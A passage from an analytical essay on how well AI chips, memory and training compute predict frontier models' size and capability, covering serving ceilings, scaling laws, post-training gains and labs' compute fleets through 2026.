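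DeepSeek and Moonshot may have avoided the limit by using Blackwells, but the formula also has problems. Jason sets d equal to the share of parameters that are active. That share includes the experts each token uses, which are split across the chips rather than copied to each one, so d is too high and the limit too low. For the 384 linked chips of Huawei's CloudMatrix, his formula gives 2.4 trillion parameters before any allowance for caches. That is almost three times the figure for an H200 server, although he writes that Huawei's chips have an even lower ceiling than the H200.

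### Spreading a model across many servers

DeepSeek's way of serving its models is the most serious difficulty for Nesov's ceilings. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that the smallest group of chips DeepSeek uses to generate answers is 320 GPUs in 40 servers. Together they have 25.6 TB of memory, about 38 times the 0.67 TB that the model needs at eight bits.

DeepSeek puts different experts on different servers, and all these servers work on the same layer at once instead of forming a pipeline. Each chip then has only a few experts to read, so adding servers doesn't add reading time. The derivation of the ceiling, however, assumes that every added system makes a request wait longer.

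This arrangement slows communication. In every layer with experts, each token's intermediate results have to travel to the servers with the right experts and back, over a network much slower than the links inside a rack. Jason calculates that this exchange takes about 7 microseconds per layer in a 72-chip rack and 1,791 microseconds across nine H200 servers. Over 60 layers, the exchange across the H200 servers takes 107 ms, almost three times the 37.5 ms that Nesov allows for a whole pass. Operators can hide part of the delay by doing other work in the meantime. Jason expects each user on the H200 servers to get between a fifth and a half of the rack's speed.

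Nesov accepts that a model can run across dozens of systems, and he treats his ceilings as soft. He replies that DeepSeek's method suits DeepSeek's models, which have few active parameters. A model with 15 times as many total and 30 times as many active parameters would have to send larger intermediate results, making the method less economical. He also sees little reason for a lab to take this trouble, because with active parameters fixed, each further increase in total parameters improves a model less, and his largest estimates already assume many experts. He is unsure whether labs could make the method fast enough for the largest models.

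A lab might also accept slower answers. Nesov estimates that a model twice as large is only somewhat smarter, but might be three times as expensive to serve if it no longer fits the efficient arrangement. Generating text slowly also delays reinforcement learning, so a lab that can stay below the ceiling has good reasons to do so. But a lab already above the ceiling gives up less by going further above it, and Nesov thinks many Chinese labs with Hopper servers were in this position. For those labs, the memory of their systems is a poor guide to model size.

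Nvidia's measurements support the idea that large models lose the most efficiency on small systems. It reports that GB300 racks process up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as H200 servers for V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as many for K3. One likely reason is that K3's weights take up 1.4 TB at four bits, which is more memory than an H200 server has, while V4-Pro's take up roughly 0.8 TB and just fit. Nvidia is selling the newer racks and these are its best results, so typical differences are probably smaller.

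### Speed and price as clues

Anyone can measure how fast a closed model generates text and look up its price. Both depend partly on the model's size, so they can help check an estimate based on memory.

A model's output speed sets an upper limit on its size, because the chips must read all the weights they use during each pass. If a model writes 160 tokens per second and each pass yields three tokens, a pass can take no more than 19 ms. In that time, an H100 server can read about 0.5 TB, or 1 trillion parameters at four bits, and a GB200 rack can read 10.8 TB, or almost 22 trillion. An outsider who doesn't know which chips are in use can therefore conclude very little from the speed, and one who does still has to guess how many tokens each pass yields.

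A low speed is even less informative, because the model may be large or the operator may be saving money by serving more users at once, which slows the output for each. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes test results for Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at a time, the rack generated almost 49,000 tokens per second in total, or 32 for each request. With five requests at a time, the same class of system generated 161 tokens per second for each, five times as many.

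The price of input tokens is more relevant to estimating a model's active parameters than its total parameters, because reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic. Output tokens cost more to produce as the text gets longer, because the chips have to read larger caches.

Nesov compares two Anthropic models in this way. Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens, and the larger Mythos 5 costs $10. He thinks Mythos 5 has at most twice as many active parameters, because he guesses that it took at most four times the compute to pretrain and applies the square-root rule. The prices fit this estimate but add little support for it, because Anthropic could have chosen them for other reasons.

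The estimated cost depends heavily on the profit margin. If Anthropic keeps 70% of the $10 as gross profit, roughly what Nesov assumes, serving a million input tokens costs it $3. If it keeps 40%, the cost is $6. The choice of chips can affect the cost much more. Jason cites Nvidia's figures for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, which cost $1.56 per million tokens to run on H200s and $0.10 on GB200 racks. Two providers' costs for the same model could therefore differ 15-fold. Price comparisons are most useful between models that one company sells at the same time, since its chips and margins for them are more likely to be similar.

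### The Inference Performance Index

Chip specifications also show why raw computing power is a bad measure of how much service a lab can provide. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100 and reads its memory 2.4 times as fast, but its scale-up system has 21 times as much memory as the H100's. An H200 does the same amount of arithmetic per second as an H100 but has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. Converting these chips into H100-equivalents by FLOP/s therefore misses most of what matters for serving a large model.

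Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to correct for this. The index also accounts for memory and for communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to Nexithon Technologies, it expresses the result as a number of GB300s.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data to calculate how much the world's capacity for agentic inference grew. Per unit of 8-bit computing power, the chips could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

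The index rates chips, so it can't give the size of any model that runs on them. It is useful for estimating how much service a lab could provide with a known set of chips. A lab can use the same capacity to serve a very large model to a few customers or a small one to many. To tell which, outsiders need other evidence, such as the number of users and how much they use the model.

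## How closely does capability follow training compute?

Outsiders estimate training compute mainly because they expect it to predict what a model can do. This expectation comes from pretraining, in which a model's errors shrink smoothly as its developer uses more compute. The relation holds less well across developers and years than within one family of models, and new training methods have weakened it further.

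### From compute to loss

Researchers measure a model's errors in predicting text as its loss. If the model gave the next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for it, which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cite as an example of a scaling law:

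loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain no matter how far a developer scaled up, because no model can predict every next word.

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of

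1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the compute, DeepMind could have made both the model and the text about 3.2 times as large. The loss would then have been

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

That is a drop of less than 4%, although the part above the unavoidable 1.69 falls by 29%. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into a higher benchmark score. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and only a few tokens depend on the chemistry or mathematics that a benchmark tests. Benchmarks also usually mark an answer as right or wrong. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 5% to 20%, its loss on that answer falls a lot, but it may still choose a wrong one. As compute grows, scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve, staying near the level of guessing at first,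 then climbing, then leveling off near the top.

Mertens and colleagues fitted such a curve to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a score, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. This would raise a score from 50% to 69%, but from 90% only to 95%.

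### How much of the difference compute explains

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models, and 45% among those from major developers. Mertens and colleagues attributed 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the top model in their last period, to compute. They concluded that scale is the main driver of progress at the frontier, and that "secret sauce" matters more for making small models efficient.

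The conclusion for the frontier depends on compute estimates for a few large closed models. Mertens and colleagues took these estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.ai, and acknowledge that they are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With their figure, compute growth accounts for more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period. With Epoch AI's figure and the same curve, it would account for about 85%. Compute also remained the largest factor when they left out the models with uncertain estimates. But their study excludes reasoning models, which now lead the benchmarks.

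### What ten times the compute is worth on the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many more benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to doubling the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organization METR.

The index is based on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. To find out what compute alone contributes, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since Meta had trained each generation with the same algorithms and data. They used the formula

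capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The average value of k was 0.168, which works out at about 9 ECI points for ten times the compute. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 give somewhat steeper slopes. Between the smallest and largest models in a generation, tenfold compute was worth 9 points for Llama 3.1, 12 for the first Llama and 15 for Llama 2.

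Given these slopes, if a compute estimate is wrong by a factor of 3, the limit for Epoch AI's "confident" label, the predicted score is off by 4 to 7 points. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 31, the limit for "speculative", the score is off by 13 to 22 points. For comparison, Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises by about 13 points a year.

Even when compute figures are accurate, models from different developers vary widely in how capable they are for their training compute. The table gives examples from the same set of scores, which Epoch AI published with its estimates of training compute.

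| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 0.93 | Confident | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | Confident | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 | Confident | 140 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 4.1 | Likely | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 38 | Confident | 129 |
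| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 380 | Likely | 138 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 16 points higher than Llama 4 Scout, though the two were trained with almost the same compute. At the rates Llama models' scores rose with compute, Meta would have needed 11 to 58 times as much compute to close that gap by scale alone. GPT-4.5 was trained with about 90 times as much compute as V3.2 and scored 9 points lower.

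Release dates explain part of this, because later models benefit from better methods. The three DeepSeek models all build on the same pretrained model. In the year between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek added only about 27% to the total compute, and the score rose by 13 points.

Little compute data is available for the newest models. Epoch AI's list gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which scored above 156. Outsiders can therefore study the relation between compute and capability mainly in open models and older closed ones, and have to assume that a similar relation holds for the models they most want to know about.

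### Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes reverses the reasoning and estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores:

1. It collects models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the score of the unknown model and reads off the compute.
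4. It checks the result by leaving out some of the scores, then combines it with anything else known about the developer's hardware.

The estimate depends on how efficiently the developer used its compute, so Epoch AI tries to compare models of similar efficiency. To estimate the compute of leading models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Llama 3. But an outsider can't be sure how efficient a model is if its compute is unknown. If Microsoft hadn't published Phi-4's size and the amount of text it trained on, an outsider using a curve through the Llama 3.1 models would have estimated its compute at more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over 40 times the true figure.

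Such estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability. Phi-4's score would fall exactly on the curve if plotted against its inferred compute, because the compute figure came from that curve. With enough models like this in the data, the relation would look almost perfect even if it were weak. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these figures from such analyses, and its database records the estimation method so that users can identify them.

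### Compute thresholds in law

Policymakers have relied on the link between compute and capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

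In a joint 2025 post on these rules, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote that compute had been a reasonable proxy when the Act was drafted, since pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute. They argued that it had since become a worse one because developers were getting more of their gains from methods that used little compute or that the rules didn't count. They still saw advantages in a threshold. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterward, and the unit is the same for every company. A threshold also only has to pick out the models that deserve closer examination, which is easier than predicting how good each one is.

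In the table, Llama 3.1 405B's training compute exceeds the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17 points higher with compute below it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, so post-training that used just over 3% as much compute would take the model past it.

### Better algorithms and data

A developer with better algorithms or data needs less compute for the same capability. If a new method cuts the requirement to a tenth, a lab that adopts it can train as though it had ten times as many chips. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

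Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, a year of improvement raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in chips would.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold gain for frontier models, excluding distilled ones, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16- to 60-fold for the compute needed to match a level that another model has already reached. Catching up is easier than advancing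 the frontier, so one would expect a higher number.

The broader measures are more useful for estimating what a lab can do with its chips, since the lab benefits from better data as much as from better algorithms. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the gain. Developers have replaced much of the raw web text with filtered text and examples made for particular tasks. They spend billions of dollars on data, which chip counts don't include.

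The gains may also depend on how much compute a lab has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the modern Transformer in these experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though the experiments stopped at 10^18. If the trend holds that far, much of what looks like steady invention comes from using one invention at a larger scale, and the labs with the most chips benefit most.

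Comparing models released at the same time controls for progress that all labs share, but not for differences between individual models. After accounting for developer, release period and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. So even a developer's own earlier models are an imperfect guide to how capable a model it will get from a given amount of compute.

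### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A pretrained model may have learned the facts and methods a problem requires but fail to combine them reliably. In reasoning training, the model works through many problems step by step, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. The model learns to check its work and try another approach, skills it would learn only slowly from predicting ordinary text.

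The joint post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers used OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as its main example. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The writers guessed that o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and thought that using that much compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

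That comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also thinks for longer before it answers, so training alone didn't produce the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence, because its scores come from a single training run. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

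Reasoning training no longer takes so little compute. In 2025, the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that starts with under 10% of pretraining's compute catches up within months, and then it can't grow much faster than the lab's supply of chips. Reflection used more than twice as much chip-time on reinforcement learning for its Beam model as on pretraining.

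The benefit also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on such conditions, although it also had little data from before reasoning models. A developer can therefore improve much faster than its compute would suggest on the tasks it trains for, without a similar speedup on others.

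### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In the strict form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that appears in a text. The term also covers training on the teacher's written answers, which requires only ordinary access to the teacher.

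DistilBERT, an early distilled model, retained 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. Compute estimates for the smaller model usually leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

The extra training can take very little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into another model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the usual formula gives about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 0.02% of the compute Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B, far too little to notice in any estimate based on chips.

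DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, and the smallest did much worse than R1 on GPQA Diamond. R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter model 62.1%, the 7-billion one 49.1% and the 1.5-billion one 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold.

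Distillation makes hardware especially unreliable as evidence of capability when the teacher model belongs to another company. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. If they did, part of their models' capability came from chips that Anthropic used, and even a perfect count of their own chips would not account for it.

### Synthetic data

Developers also use models to write pretraining text, such as explanations, exercises and worked solutions. This synthetic text can cover a subject more clearly and systematically than web pages do, so a model trained on it learns more from each token. The text can also pass on some of the knowledge of the model that wrote it.

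Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a large amount of text generated by GPT-4o. Phi-4 scores about the same on the ECI as Llama 3.1 405B, which used 41 times as much training compute. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers estimate that generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining Phi-4. Including it would raise Phi-4's total from 0.93 × 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so it explains almost none of the difference. Training GPT-4o took more compute than generating the text, but OpenAI supplied that compute and Phi-4's total leaves it out.

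Epoch AI notes that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for benchmarks, so Phi-4's advantage may be smaller in real use.

Some methods are hard to fit into any definition of training compute. Moonshot had models create practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the US order didn't. According to the same post, neither counts the compute used to train reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

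### Tools and longer thinking

A trained model can do more if it has a web browser, a place to run code or more time to think. A calculation it might get wrong from memory becomes easy when it can write a short program, and a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chance to find mistakes. OpenAI's o3 performed much better with tools than without them. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to a user's files and software.

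Giving a model more time to think can change its performance without changing its training compute. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 at two levels of thinking time. With the same weights, the longer setting shifted the model's balance between coding and reasoning by 7.8 percentage points toward reasoning, on the paper's own measure. The extra computation runs on the chips that serve the model, so a lab with plenty of them can offer a more capable product than its training runs would suggest, at least to customers who will pay for it.

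### DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731

DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, is a recent example of how much can change after pretraining. DeepSeek published a preview in April 2026 and the official version, V4-Flash-0731, at the end of July. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026), the company says it retrained the model without changing its structure or size. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the retraining as a new round of fine-tuning, which is a form of post-training.

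V4-Flash improved mainly on long, many-step agent tasks. Its score on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 61.8 to 82.7, according to Nvidia's page for the model. The share of tasks it failed fell by more than half in about three months. The preview of V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many total parameters, had scored 72.1.

Estimates of pretraining compute based on parameter and token counts would be the same for both versions of V4-Flash, and so would estimates of the chips needed for pretraining. An outsider who knew these figures exactly could not have predicted the jump from them.

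But the result doesn't mean that model size no longer matters. DeepSeek compared the updated V4-Flash with the April preview of V4-Pro, which hadn't received the new post-training. With the same post-training, the larger V4-Pro might well lead again. DeepSeek also set out to improve performance on agent tasks in particular, so general capability probably improved less than performance on this benchmark.

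### Would total compute be a better measure?

One reply to all these examples is that the methods need chips too. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data require running models on someone's chips, distillation requires a teacher model that someone has trained, and researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. Epoch AI finds that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments rather than final training runs. On this view, capability still follows compute, as long as the count includes more than the final run.

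The ranking of the best models broadly supports the reply. Epoch AI reports that every model to reach the frontier of the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, where the largest spenders on compute are based. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Its spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. In November, its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index.

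However, companies that spend more on compute also have other advantages, such as more money for researchers and data. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A company with a good model also earns more, which lets it buy more chips, so the capability may come before the compute. A huge training run doesn't guarantee a leading model either. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than GPT-4.5, and scored 147. A month later, GPT-5 scored 150 with perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Both compute figures are speculative.

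Total compute would therefore be a better measure of a lab's general strength than the compute of one pretraining run, but a poor way to predict a particular model's score. A FLOP of reasoning training can add far more capability than a FLOP of further pretraining, so adding them up is misleading. Experiments can contribute to several later models, and it isn't obvious how to divide their compute among those models. The same problem arises with a teacher model, because if ten students learn from it, counting its full training compute toward each of them would count it ten times.

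Outsiders also have little information on total compute. Epoch AI says it lacks enough data on labs' overall budgets to compare them properly, and mostly has estimates for individual training runs. Anthropic's $10 billion covers the whole company, including the chips that serve customers, so outsiders can't tell how much of it went into Fable 5.2.

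## Do labs with more or newer chips release better models?

If hardware is good evidence of capability, the labs with the newest or the most chips should release the best models. In late 2026, this was only roughly true for the number of chips. The three US labs with the most computing power at the end of 2025 had the best models a year later, but Anthropic, which had the top score, had about a third less computing power than OpenAI. The age of a lab's chips predicts the quality of its models even less well, because labs train some of their largest models on chips that are several years old.

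### How long chips stay in use

Epoch AI measured how long developers keep using each chip design to train frontier models, from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This gave 149 models trained on 14 commercial designs, not counting gaming cards.

A chip's last model can't be identified while labs still use the chip, so Epoch AI excluded any design with a frontier model in the previous seven months. On newer chips, 95% of the gaps between consecutive frontier models had been seven months or less. This left twelve designs. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with all the notable models in its database, using a six-month cutoff.

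| Models counted | Chip designs | Median time in use | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, chips older than Nvidia's V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| Frontier models, V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| All notable models, V100 and newer | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3–6.5 years |

The last median is lower because it includes chips that few developers adopted. The figure of 3.9 years comes from only five designs, so one more could move it noticeably. It's also slightly too high as a measure of training, since developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. Epoch AI didn't know which chips 24 of the frontier models were trained on, but judged that only nine of these models could affect the results.

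Epoch AI's study defined the frontier by training compute instead of benchmark scores. It shows that some of the ten largest training runs can still use chips almost four years old, but it doesn't measure how good the resulting models are. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so it would be normal for some of the largest models of 2026 to be trained on H100s. Nesov's size estimates for 2026 are also consistent with this.

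### From a chip's launch to its first models

Nesov estimates that the first cloud customers can rent a new chip system six to nine months after the first deliveries, and that a lab needs another 12 to 18 months to get enough of them to serve a large user base, for a total of 18 to 27 months. Until then, the lab's main model has to fit in the memory of the older systems.

Nvidia had planned its 72-chip GB200 racks for 2024, but customers got meaningful access to them only around spring 2025. Nesov expected OpenAI to have enough for its main model in 2026, possibly late in the year. Labs get new chips gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026, and that it was due to reach a million in November.

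Training can start sooner because it needs one large cluster instead of a whole fleet. At Colossus 2, builders began clearing land in February 2025, and Epoch AI believes the first 110,000 GB200s were running by October. A three-month pretraining run that started then would have ended in January 2026, and post-training would still have followed.

Chips can also sit unused after they ship. In September 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, gave a sales forecast that some analysts found cautious. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, replied, "We can ship significantly more," but said he worried whether customers would deploy the chips on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). A large chip order in late 2026 may therefore affect a lab's models in 2027 or 2028, but it has almost no effect on the lab's next release.

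### Compute and model rankings

Given these delays, it is reasonable to compare a lab's compute at the end of 2025 with its models of late 2026. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the five US developers with the most compute. The scores are from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Artificial Analysis published the scores for OpenAI and Google in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) at the end of September, and the other two in November.

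| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | Model and score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 4 Argon, 53 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Muse Wonder, 44 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Outside the top three labs |

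The three developers with the most compute are also the three with the best models. This is only weak evidence for the hardware argument, because with five labs it would happen by chance one time in ten. Within the top three, the order by compute doesn't match the order by score. Anthropic has the highest score, although Epoch AI judged that it almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI, so the gap in the table overstates Anthropic's lead.

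One shouldn't expect differences in compute this small to predict how the labs' models rank. When Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods, ten times the compute raised the ECI score by 9 to 15 points. If labs put similar shares of their chips into training, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, a factor of about 1.5, would be worth roughly two points. Its lead over SpaceXAI, a factor of 2.8, would be worth four to seven. The frontier rises by about 13 points a year, so even the largest difference in the table amounts to four to six months of progress. A lab can easily gain or lose that much through the timing of a release.

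Google's score depends heavily on the date of the comparison. Argon was its first model above the small "Flash" class in more than seven months. Just before Argon came out, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 41 points, 12 fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Afterward Google was level with OpenAI, although neither company's chip fleet had changed much.

The labs also divide their chips differently. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve its products, which have around a billion users. Half of OpenAI's total is 870,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic could match that by using 73% of its smaller fleet for research and training.

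The comparison also has a selection problem. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers these five developers because they have the most compute, so it leaves out labs with good models but few chips, such as the leading Chinese ones. Those labs are the most likely to count against the hardware argument.

### Google's and Meta's fleets

Google has more AI chips than any other company, but Google DeepMind may have had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it in its own TPUs. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use Gemini. DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. Epoch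 AI guesses that slightly under half of Google's total goes to DeepMind and to serving its models.

Google's chip supply is growing fast. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026). Those TPUs have as much computing power as 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total and more than DeepMind's entire estimated compute at the end of 2025. But some TPUs go to Google's competitor Anthropic, so not all of the increase helps Gemini.

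DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and more organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is better evidence than a comparison between labs, because DeepMind knows how much compute it used and can compare Argon with its own earlier models. But both increased at once, so we can't tell how well Argon would have done with only one of the increases.

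Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI had in use. About half of Meta's computing power went to recommending posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. The share that Epoch AI assigns to Meta's AI lab was still 84% of Anthropic's total, but Meta's Muse Wonder scored 21 points lower than Fable 5.2. A 16% difference in compute can't explain that gap. However, the score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, a more capable version. Meta also made frontier AI a priority only in late 2025, so its researchers may not have had time to make full use of the chips.

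### Who uses the largest data centers

The largest AI data center in the world belongs to SpaceX, whose own models are not among the leaders. Since August 2024, the largest has belonged at different times to Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic has not owned the largest in that period, but it uses Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which became the largest three times between June 2025 and March 2026. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which also held the record, serves both Microsoft and OpenAI.

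Even a list of users can mislead. Epoch AI's table of record holders lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's older site, Colossus 1, in every row back to 2024, but Anthropic agreed to take over the site only in May 2026 (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). Someone who took the early rows literally would credit Anthropic with chips that a competitor was using at the time.

SpaceX owns about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, but other companies use an unknown and possibly large share of them. Anthropic now uses all of Colossus 1, which has about 276,000 H100-equivalents. *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (HotHardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic also began expanding into Colossus 2 in June, and puts the price at $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Reflection, the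 developer of Beam, agreed to rent GB300s at Colossus 2 from July for $150 million a month.

Saleem takes the rentals as a reason to doubt the future of Grok, SpaceX's own model. This is plausible, because a lab that could use all its chips to make better models would have less reason to rent them to competitors. Another possible explanation is that Colossus 1 mixes H100s, H200s and GB200s, which Tom's Hardware reported made it unsuitable for training Grok but usable for inference. "Unsuitable" is probably too strong, since Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) had described the same site as the largest AI training cluster. SpaceX may also just have wanted the money before its upcoming stock market listing.

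### Spending on compute

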